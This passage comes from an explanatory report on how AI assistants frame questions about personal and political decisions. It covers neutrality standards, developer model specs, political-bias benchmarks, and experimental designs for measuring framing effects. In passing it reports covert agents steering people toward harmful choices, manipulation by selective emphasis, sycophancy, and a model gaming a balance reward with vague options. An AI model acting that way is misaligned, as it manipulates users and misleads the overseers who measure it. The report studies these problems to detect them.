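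Stray and colleagues' standard judges answers by approval, but they expect it to encourage accuracy too, because people will object when an answer misrepresents their side or makes misleading arguments for the other. They leave this question for future research. The standard could also discourage accuracy: if a false belief is popular on one side, a correct answer may lose approval there, and a vaguer one could be rated more neutral.

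### What approval of answers says about questions

Before participants rated any answers, the researchers had chosen the questions that divided them into sides. For gun control, they considered three wordings from past surveys, including one about whether people favored or opposed stricter laws. They based theirs on a question about whether it is more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership, partly because it offered the most distinct positions. This is a reasonable way to find two groups who disagree, but a participant who wanted both background checks and broad ownership rights had to join one of them. The balanced answers then gave each group a paragraph. The results show that an answer can be fair between two positions, but they provide little evidence about whether those were the right positions to choose.

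Some participants objected when answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, a frame they found dehumanizing. Giving each side its own paragraph of costs and benefits wouldn't satisfy them.

People can also judge an answer more easily than a question. A conservative who reads two paragraphs on gun control can see whether the argument for their side is any good. The question "Career or relationship?" contains no argument to judge, and people may not notice what it leaves out until an hour later. The participants were also reading replies to prompts that other people had written, so no assistant was framing a decision of their own. Approval doesn't measure influence either, and in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the models didn't indicate whose values had shifted.

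The method could still work for questions. Researchers could show opening questions about gun policy to people on both sides and ask whether each was a fair place to start. For job offers, they could ask the same of people who had accepted similar offers and people who had refused them. A question that makes sense only to those who accepted is probably slanted. Neutral questions may be scarce, though. Stray and colleagues looked for neutral questions that people had posted, but they couldn't find a suitable one about school vouchers and had to write it themselves.

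Both sides of a debate could also approve of a question because they overlook the same thing. For example, supporters and opponents of gun control might both approve of "Is this about stopping criminals or defending yourself?", even though it leaves out suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths.

### What the person would accept after seeing alternatives

For a personal decision, the person's own opinion matters most. A question meets this standard if the person still thinks it was a good way to approach the problem after seeing other ways to frame it. Questions that would look one-sided to anyone else can meet this standard. For someone deciding whether to move for a job, "What do you owe your partner?" leaves out the salary, but it may be the right question if they once promised never to move again.

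Near the end of a conversation, an assistant could ask, "We've mostly talked about this as a choice between your career and your relationship. You could also see it as a question about where you want to live in ten years, or about a promise. Would either have been a better place to start?" If the person says yes, the assistant can start again from there.

People may turn down the alternatives just because they have already spent half an hour on the first frame. They also tend to accept what an assistant suggests. Barari and colleagues found that people confirmed nearly all of a chatbot's interpretations of their answers. The assistant also picks the alternatives, so it could make its first frame look good by offering two silly ones. Offering the alternatives before the person has answered anything would reduce the first problem, but the conversation would then start with a list.

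The standard is weakest where people have firm views. After looking at five ways to frame gun policy, a committed gun owner might still prefer "Freedom or government control?" and a gun control supporter might prefer "Children's lives or the gun lobby?" Each would be sincerely satisfied with a loaded question. Requiring approval from people on both sides would rule out both of these questions.

### Disclosing the frame

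An assistant can always tell people that it has framed the choice. "I've split this into your career and your relationship, but that's only one way to divide it" takes a few seconds to read and gives the person a chance to object. A designer can meet this standard without deciding what a fair frame would be.

An assistant could disclose a terrible frame and keep using it. Disclosure also may not remove the frame's influence. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people that a writing assistant was biased didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. Thaler and Sunstein proposed a stricter test, the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. It holds that an institution shouldn't steer people in any way that it couldn't defend to them in public. A designer can apply this test before anyone uses the assistant, by writing down why it asks about one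 thing before another and whether users would accept that reason. The test would rule out choosing a question because it keeps people chatting.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, make disclosure one of five principles for AI journaling tools. Their Reflective Agency Framework draws on Aristotle and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. It aims to protect people's ability to interpret their own lives. The principles are:

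- Internal origination: reflection and its meaning should start with the user.
- Calibrated responsiveness: the tool should adjust its support to the user's state of mind and otherwise step back.
- Reflective ambiguity: it should leave room for several interpretations.
- Transparency of mediation: users should be able to see how it arrives at its interpretations.
- Self-continuity and ethical flourishing: it should support growth over time, in line with the user's values.

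Kim and colleagues used the framework to review six apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. Mindsera automatically summarized users' moods in figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Neither Mindsera nor Rosebud explained why a particular suggestion had appeared. The researchers also reported that none of the apps openly acknowledged using AI during a session, though Wysa did if the user asked.

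They then surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Fourteen wanted at least occasional reminders that they were dealing with AI, while four preferred none. Fifteen found help that expanded an entry, such as a prompt, "very helpful", and 10 found help that condensed it, such as a summary, "very helpful". When the researchers asked what an app should do after misreading an entry, 11 wanted an easy way to correct it, and nobody chose a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory and note that users may not prefer what helps them in the long run.

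Reflective ambiguity is a good argument against making people choose between two opposing options. Internal origination is harder to apply, because under a strict reading an assistant couldn't mention remote work to someone who hadn't thought of it. Supporting ethical flourishing also requires some idea of what flourishing is. The framework is better as a guide to letting people decide what their experiences mean than as a definition of neutrality.

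### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the goal as helping users make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that the rules also prohibited steering by selective emphasis and barred developers who build on the models from presenting an AI as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

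These rules are difficult to apply to questions. A model that asks "Is this about your career or your relationship?" out of habit has no agenda, so a ban on agendas doesn't cover the question. But every question emphasizes something, so a ban on all selective emphasis would leave a model unable to ask any. In March 2026, OpenAI also focused on intent, committing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages (instructions that set up a model's behavior) to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective.

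The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganized the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who is about to send an angry email they might later regret. OpenAI wants the model to "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but not to treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This comes closest to the standard of acceptance by the person, and usefully adds that the model can't accept on the person's behalf.

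An angry email is an easy case, because most people can guess which choice they would regret, but the job offer is a difficult one. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with difficult cases. Under the passages he discusses, models should also seek clarification when they need it, but none of the passages covers which options a clarifying question should offer.

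Anthropic has a similar document for its models, called a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and be wary of promoting its own views. The constitution treats misleading framing and selective emphasis as forms of deception, and it warns against false balance. Designers can extend these principles to questions, but they would have to decide for themselves when a pair of options becomes misleading.

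### Where the standards disagree

The career-or-relationship question and the gun question are both false dichotomies, but they fare quite differently under the five standards. Nobody has tested either question against all five, so some of these assessments are guesses.

| Standard | "Is this about your career or your relationship?" | Stricter gun control or broad gun rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposite sides | Passes, with one word for each side | Passes, with one policy for each side |
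| Inclusion of every reasonable position | Fails, because it leaves out friends, promises and remote work | Fails, because it leaves out people who want both |
| Approval from opposing sides | Hard to apply, because there are no established sides | Probably passes, because each side would recognize its own position |
| Acceptance after seeing alternatives | Depends on the person, and fails if the real worry is a promise | Probably passes with people firmly on one side, and fails with those who want both |
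| Disclosure of the frame | Fails as worded, but one more sentence would fix it | Fails as worded, but one more sentence would fix it |

For political questions, approval from opposing sides seems the best main standard. Millions of people with conflicting views may use the same assistant, and each side can catch slants that the other would miss. The designer should also check that the framing is fair to people who belong to neither side, since the two sides won't object on their behalf if they are satisfied themselves.

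A reflection agent that helps with a personal decision should rely mainly on the frame the person accepts after seeing alternatives. The list of alternatives should be reasonably inclusive, because people can't choose a frame they have never seen. Equal treatment is still useful for finding faults. If an assistant questions everyone who wants to leave and encourages everyone who wants to stay, something is wrong, even if each of them liked the conversation. Disclosure takes little enough effort to add in either case.

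When the standards conflict over a personal decision, the person's view should usually prevail. If they find "What do you owe your partner?" more useful than a balanced question, the assistant has no good reason to insist on balance. The conflict is harder to resolve when it involves the partner, who also has to live with the decision but isn't part of the conversation. The person may be happy with "What would you regret not doing?", but that question can lead to a decision without anyone mentioning the partner's job or father. The assistant should mention both at least once, even though the person hasn't asked it to.

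## Testing an assistant's framings

An assistant may not meet the standard its designer chooses. In the career trial, for example, GPT-4o mostly did not follow the instructions about its manner. A designer therefore has to measure what an assistant asks, and then test whether its questions change what people think. AI companies already publish tests of political bias, and designers can borrow much of their method, although those tests grade answers instead of questions.

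### Tests of political answers

Anthropic tests its models with mirrored pairs of prompts, which differ only in which side the person leans toward. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with requests for persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. One pair covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the replies and scored each model on even-handedness (whether both requests get help of similar depth and quality), how often its replies acknowledge the opposing view, and how often it refuses to help.

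In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Models acknowledged opposing views much less often, and the highest reported rate was 46%, for Opus 4.1. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The comparison isn't exact because Anthropic ran only some models with their usual system prompts, which it found can noticeably affect even-handedness.

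Since a Claude model was grading Claude, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. When judging whether pairs were even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85% of the time. Graders who give most pairs the same label will often agree by chance, which makes these figures less impressive. If two graders each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Graders can also apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the person had asked.

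Claude's scores have since risen. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In October, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, found no information on how many pairs were behind that result, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 pairs, and a judge model from another company passed the two Claude models it tested on 34 to 36 of them. This test is too small to confirm or contradict the 99%, because even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

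OpenAI grades each reply separately. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal ones to emotionally charged conservative ones. GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 1 (lower is better) by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
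- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 for bias and o3 scored 0.138, where zero is a perfect score. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Bias was most common in replies to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

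Two of these faults also occur in questions about personal decisions. An assistant amplifies the user's viewpoint if it repeats the user's phrase "abandon my partner" in its options. It covers the sides unequally if it asks three questions about the drawbacks of moving and none about the drawbacks of staying.

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, assume that what counts as neutral depends on the request. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals, then wrote separate rules for different types of prompt. If someone asks for the case for one side, the model should give it. If a question contains a loaded premise, the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. If a question is about values, the model should give a balanced answer. An AI judge uses these rules to decide whether each reply is approximately neutral.

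Experts who applied these rules independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. (Alpha is read like Cohen's kappa but also works with more than two people.) The AI judge matched the experts' final verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 83% of 3,135 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 on 82%, GPT-5.5 on 75% and Grok 4.3 on 70%. Among failures that leaned to one side, Grok's leaned right about four times as often as left, while those of the other three leaned left 5 to 16 times as often as right. Opus 4.7 had scored 95% on Anthropic's test, so results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and rules. Outsiders can't fully check the rules in this case because the complete flowcharts are proprietary.

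An assistant's framing can also change with the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the first two groups and used it to locate the neutral passages between them. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell as the choice of model did. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so part of the effect may come from the translations.

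In a separate analysis modeled on Anthropic's test, an AI judge found 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. The unevenness was concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and nearly always favored the side arguing for the position. The even-handed share ranged from 86% to 97% across three judge models, although the same topics were worst under all three. A designer therefore can't compare a 95% score from one judge with a 99% score from another.

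None of these tests would detect a badly chosen pair of options, because an assistant that asks everyone "Is this about your career or your relationship?" is even-handed. The tests from Anthropic and OpenAI also grade only what a model writes in response to a request, and Anthropic's covers one reply at a time. An assistant that concludes "so it's the relationship" two turns later would go unnoticed.

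### Collecting and coding an assistant's questions

To test questions, a designer first needs a sample of conversations, preferably real ones that users have agreed to share. A random sample may contain very few relevant ones. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations suggested that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 American conversations would contain about one with such a request.

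Tests should also cover less familiar topics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters probably know less about these, so an assistant's framing may matter more than in a debate about abortion. For a reflection agent, the sample should include unusual decisions as well as job offers and breakups.

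If there are too few real conversations, testers can write opening messages, but should write many different ones. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variation in the neutral point was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. The prompts for those passages differed only in details such as genre, emphasis and wording, and removing randomness from the models' output didn't change the result. Testers will therefore learn more from fifty differently worded messages about a job offer than from fifty replies to the same message.

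Testers should next extract every option set, recording the assistant's exact words, each option, whether the person could choose several, and which options the person had already mentioned. They should also keep the turns that follow, which show what the assistant did with the answer. When an assistant displays its options on a card, ordinary software can copy them from the log. A person or a model is needed only to find options within a sentence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) recommends using models only for the steps that require judgment in automated judges generally.

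Coders can then look for four things:

| What to code | How to code it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Compare the options with what people say when they answer an open question | "Career or relationship?" leaves out friends |
| Order | Note which option comes first, and whether the person mentioned it first | "Stay" is first in 80% of lists |
| Loaded words | Mark words that someone who favors the option would reject, and note whether the person used them first | "Uproot your partner" |
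| Demands to decide | Mark each turn that asks the person to settle on one option, and each repeat after "both" or "I don't know" | "Which one would you realistically choose?" |

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 manipulation techniques that coders can adapt to identify subtler problems. They include leaving out the background someone needs to understand an event, and dwelling on one side's failures while ignoring its successes. "How would you cope with being lonely there?" is an example of the second technique if the assistant never asks what would be hard about staying.

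To test whether an assistant treats people differently depending on which way they lean, testers can send it mirrored pairs of messages that differ only in that leaning. One message about an offer might end, "I'm leaning toward taking it," and the other, "I'm leaning toward turning it down." The person should sound equally certain in both, because models defer more to people who express conviction.

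Swapping the two options tests the effect of order. The tester writes the same message twice, once with the job before the partner and once with the order reversed, and checks which the assistant puts first in its question. If "career" comes first in 80 of 100 replies to the job-first version and 78 of 100 replies to the other, the model has a habit of putting career first. If the figures are 80 and 20, it is copying the user's order. Shuffling the options fixes both problems, but a habit may also show up in what the assistant asks next, so it helps to know which problem is present.

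People have to check the coding, even if a model does most of it. Two people should independently label a few hundred turns, and the tester should compare their labels with each other before comparing the model's labels with theirs. If people can't agree on what counts as a loaded word, a high score for the model means little. The tester should set aside some of the labeled turns until the model's instructions are final. Otherwise, the tester may just be adjusting the instructions to fit those examples.

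People can disagree even about simple labels. In *NewsBench*, fact-checking experts judged whether claims were true, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.39). Most of their disagreements were about how strict to be, for instance whether the evidence supported a claim about what "most states" say. Goldfarb and colleagues treat persistent disagreement as a sign that the definition is unclear, so they revise it. Once people can apply the definition consistently, Goldfarb and colleagues keep it fixed and adjust only the AI judge. Otherwise, testers could gradually redefine "loaded" as whatever the model detects.

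Some disagreements will remain because people have different values. Someone who has just refused a transfer may disagree with someone who has just accepted one about whether "put your partner first" is loaded. The coding team should include people of both kinds, and the results should show where they differed.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer asks 200 people with job offers in another city, "What has been on your mind since the offer came?" Coders record the main concern in each answer and compare it with two sets of options: "career or relationship?" and the longer list from earlier, which adds "leaving friends and home" and "I can't tell yet".

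| Main concern | People | In "career or relationship?" | In the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pay and the work | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| The partner's job and family | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving friends and home | 32 | No | Yes |
| Whether they could work remotely | 20 | No | No |
| A promise to the partner | 8 | No | No |
| Health, visas and other matters | 20 | No | No |

Coverage is the share of the answers people give unprompted that an option set contains. For "career or relationship?" it is (70 + 50) / 200 = 60%. For the longer list it is 152 / 200 = 76%. The 95% margin of error for a share p from n people is

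1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is about 7 percentage points for the first figure and 6 for the second.

Part of this result depends on the coders' decision that "relationship" doesn't include a promise to the partner. They decided this because a person who picked "relationship" would probably get questions about the partner's job rather than the promise. Counting the promise would raise the first figure to 64%.

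Coverage is easy to inflate. An option labeled "practical and personal matters" would bring it close to 100% without helping anyone, so coders should count a concern only if a person who has it would recognize it in the option. Coverage also gives little weight to rare concerns. Adding the promise would raise the score by only 4 points, though it may be the whole problem for the eight people with that concern. And because coverage relies on what people think of unprompted, it can't reveal options that hardly anybody thinks of. The designer still has to look for those by considering the viewpoints of the partner, the employer and others.

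Next, the designer writes 200 mirrored pairs of messages, each pair about a different situation. In one message the person leans toward going, and in the other they lean toward staying. Coders check whether the assistant's first question is about a drawback of the option the person leans toward.

| The assistant asked about a drawback | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Of both leanings | 64 |
| Only when the person leaned toward going | 60 |
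| Only when the person leaned toward staying | 20 |
| Of neither | 56 |

People who lean toward going get such a question 124 times out of 200 (62%), and people who lean toward staying get one 84 times (42%). The gap is 20 percentage points. Because the messages come in pairs, its margin of error depends on the pairs in which the assistant behaved differently. If b and c are the two numbers of such pairs, the margin is

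1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 60, c = 20 and n = 200, this gives 1.96 × √72 / 200, or about 8 points. So the true gap is probably between 12 and 28 points, and the observed gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The designer should also report that the assistant treated the two people differently in 80 of the 200 pairs. If those differences had split evenly, with 40 in each direction, the gap would have been zero, but many users would still have received one-sided questions.

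An assistant can reasonably ask about the drawbacks of moving more often than those of staying, because moving costs more and is harder to undo. To check whether this explains a gap, the designer could write more pairs in which the person already lives in the new city and is considering a job back in the old one. If the assistant still asks more questions of whoever wants to move, it is being cautious about moving. If it asks more questions of whoever wants to stay in the new city, it is favoring the old one.

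### Testing the effect on people

These measurements describe the assistant's questions but not their influence on people. To measure that influence, a designer needs to randomly assign people to different framings and keep everything else the same, including the model, the instructions, the time limit and the number of turns. For example, one group of people with job offers might get the career-or-relationship question, another the security-or-adventure question, and a third an open question.

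The conversation after the first question is harder to control because the assistant responds to what people say. The simplest solution is to follow the question with a fixed request, such as "Tell me more about that," and no further input from the model. If this experiment shows an effect, a second can let the assistant continue freely to test whether conversation strengthens or weakens that effect. Starting with free conversation would produce a more realistic result, but researchers couldn't tell which part of the conversation caused it.

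Participants should rate which way they lean before they get the question, for example from 0 (certain to refuse) to 100 (certain to accept). Afterward, they rate it again and write down what matters to the decision. Coders who don't know which question each person got can count the considerations. They should count ideas and not just words, since people who have read the word "career" will naturally use it.

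A week later, the researchers should ask about the same decision (Rahman and colleagues switched to a different one), starting with an open question that doesn't remind people of the frame. Some participants will have accepted or refused their offers by then. Researchers should keep them in the study and record what they chose, because even a brief influence may have a lasting result if it comes when someone is deciding.

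Researchers can ask whether participants noticed any influence, but they shouldn't treat a "no" as evidence that there was none. Each person sees only one question and can't know how they would have answered another. Comparing the groups shows whether the wording changed the answers. In the experiments with covert agents, few people voiced suspicion even when the agents were shifting their choices toward harmful options.

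The number of people depends on the size of effect the designer wants to detect. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n = 16 / d² per group

where d is the effect size. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. An effect of d = 0.4 requires 100 people per group, and d = 0.2 requires 400. With three groups, that makes 300 or 1,200 people in total.

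The same rule gives a rough sample size for studies of choices. If about half of people would accept the offer, a shift of 10 percentage points corresponds to d = 0.2, so detecting it also takes about 400 people per group. Most designers will find it easier to detect a change in how strongly people lean than in what they choose.

Measuring people before the question reduces the number of participants needed. If the earlier rating has a correlation of r with the later one, the required sample shrinks by a factor of 1 − r². With r = 0.7, that means about half as many people. Dropouts increase the number to recruit. If a quarter don't return after a week, the study needs 134 recruits to end up with 100. The results may also be biased if more people drop out of one group than another, so researchers should report dropouts separately for each group.

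A framing may be harmful even if a small experiment finds no difference. With 100 people per group, the margin of error for d is about 0.28, so a result of zero is still compatible with an effect of 0.2 in either direction. A designer who wants to call two questions interchangeable should decide in advance the largest difference they would accept and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

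Participants with real job offers could be worse off if a framing misleads them. The researchers should avoid recruiting anyone who has to answer the employer that day. They should also show every participant the other framings, normally after the measurement a week later, because seeing them earlier would interfere with it. Participants who must decide sooner should see them before deciding.

### Why simulated people are a poor substitute

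Because recruiting 1,200 people is expensive, a designer could instead ask language models to play people with job offers. This would work only if models responded to framing as people do, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

Early results were discouraging. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023), Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models survey questions with changes that shift people's answers, such as asking whether to "forbid" something rather than "allow" it. The models' answers generally didn't shift as people's do. They also shifted in response to changes such as typing errors, which made no significant difference to people's answers.

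Those models are long out of date, and newer ones can do better on familiar material. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT models reproduced people's overall biases. But the decisions came from classic experiments that were probably described in the models' training data. The researchers could also check the results against real people's answers, which a designer with a new pair of options doesn't have.

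Testing new options on models can mislead designers about how people will respond. In the moral dilemmas from Choi and colleagues, models strongly favored the added options that GPT-5 had written, while people did not. A designer who had tested the options only on models would have wrongly concluded that people would find GPT-5's far more appealing. Results also depend on which model is used. In the experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded terms reversed many of GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers but hardly any of Claude Haiku 5.5's. Simulating people with GPT-6 Luna would therefore have suggested a serious framing problem, while using Claude Haiku 5.5 would have suggested almost none.

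A simulated user also can't come back a week later having talked to a partner, slept badly and visited the new city. Simulated users are still useful for checking the assistant. A designer can have them answer "both" a thousand times to see whether the assistant repeats the question, or have them supply differently worded messages for the mirrored pairs. The designer shouldn't count their answers as evidence of what people would think or choose.

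### Training on the measurements

Developers can train an assistant on automatic scores of its framing. Phan and colleagues tried this with political replies, comparing how models treat matched subjects from the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

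The Sentiment Consistency score measures whether a model uses similar rhetoric about both subjects, and the Helpfulness Consistency score measures whether it does what the person asked. Each score alone is easy to cheat. A model can get a good sentiment score by hedging about everything, or a good helpfulness score by enthusiastically arguing whatever position the prompt suggests.

The training combines them. For prompts that target rhetoric, a judge model compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gives the highest balance score to replies halfway between. It also scores the reply's helpfulness. The reward is

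reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying matters here, because a useless reply gets nothing however balanced it is. Other training prompts reward helpfulness alone. Phan and colleagues used about 500 prompts of each type to train Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 21% | 52% |
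| Qwen3-14B after training | 62% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |

The small model overtook every leading model in the comparison. It also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's set of paired requests, which uses quite different prompts. Simply giving Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness helped much less. The models' rhetoric became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

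This is good evidence that training can change how a model treats opposing subjects, but weaker evidence that the result is fair. A model judged the replies during training, and another model judged the final results. The judge's assessment of balance also depended on model-written examples for either side, so any slant in them would carry over into the training. Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of all replies, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same score as one that half-helped both. The topics were mainly American or Western, each test involved a single reply, and the researchers didn't measure whether the trained model influenced people less.

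Phan and colleagues suggest that the same method could reduce sycophancy by using one example that flatters the user and another that contradicts them. For a reflection agent, a developer could use one example that encourages whatever the person leans toward and another that always objects to it. The reward would favor questions between these two extremes.

But a model could earn that reward by asking everyone "Is this about your career or your relationship?", because the question neither encourages nor objects and is the same whichever way the person leans. The developer would need to multiply the reward by a score for coverage, so that questions leaving out most people's concerns would earn little. The model might then learn to offer twelve options, or to add vague ones that seem to cover everything. A limit on the number of options would prevent the long lists, but people would still have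 to read a sample of the questions to catch vague options.
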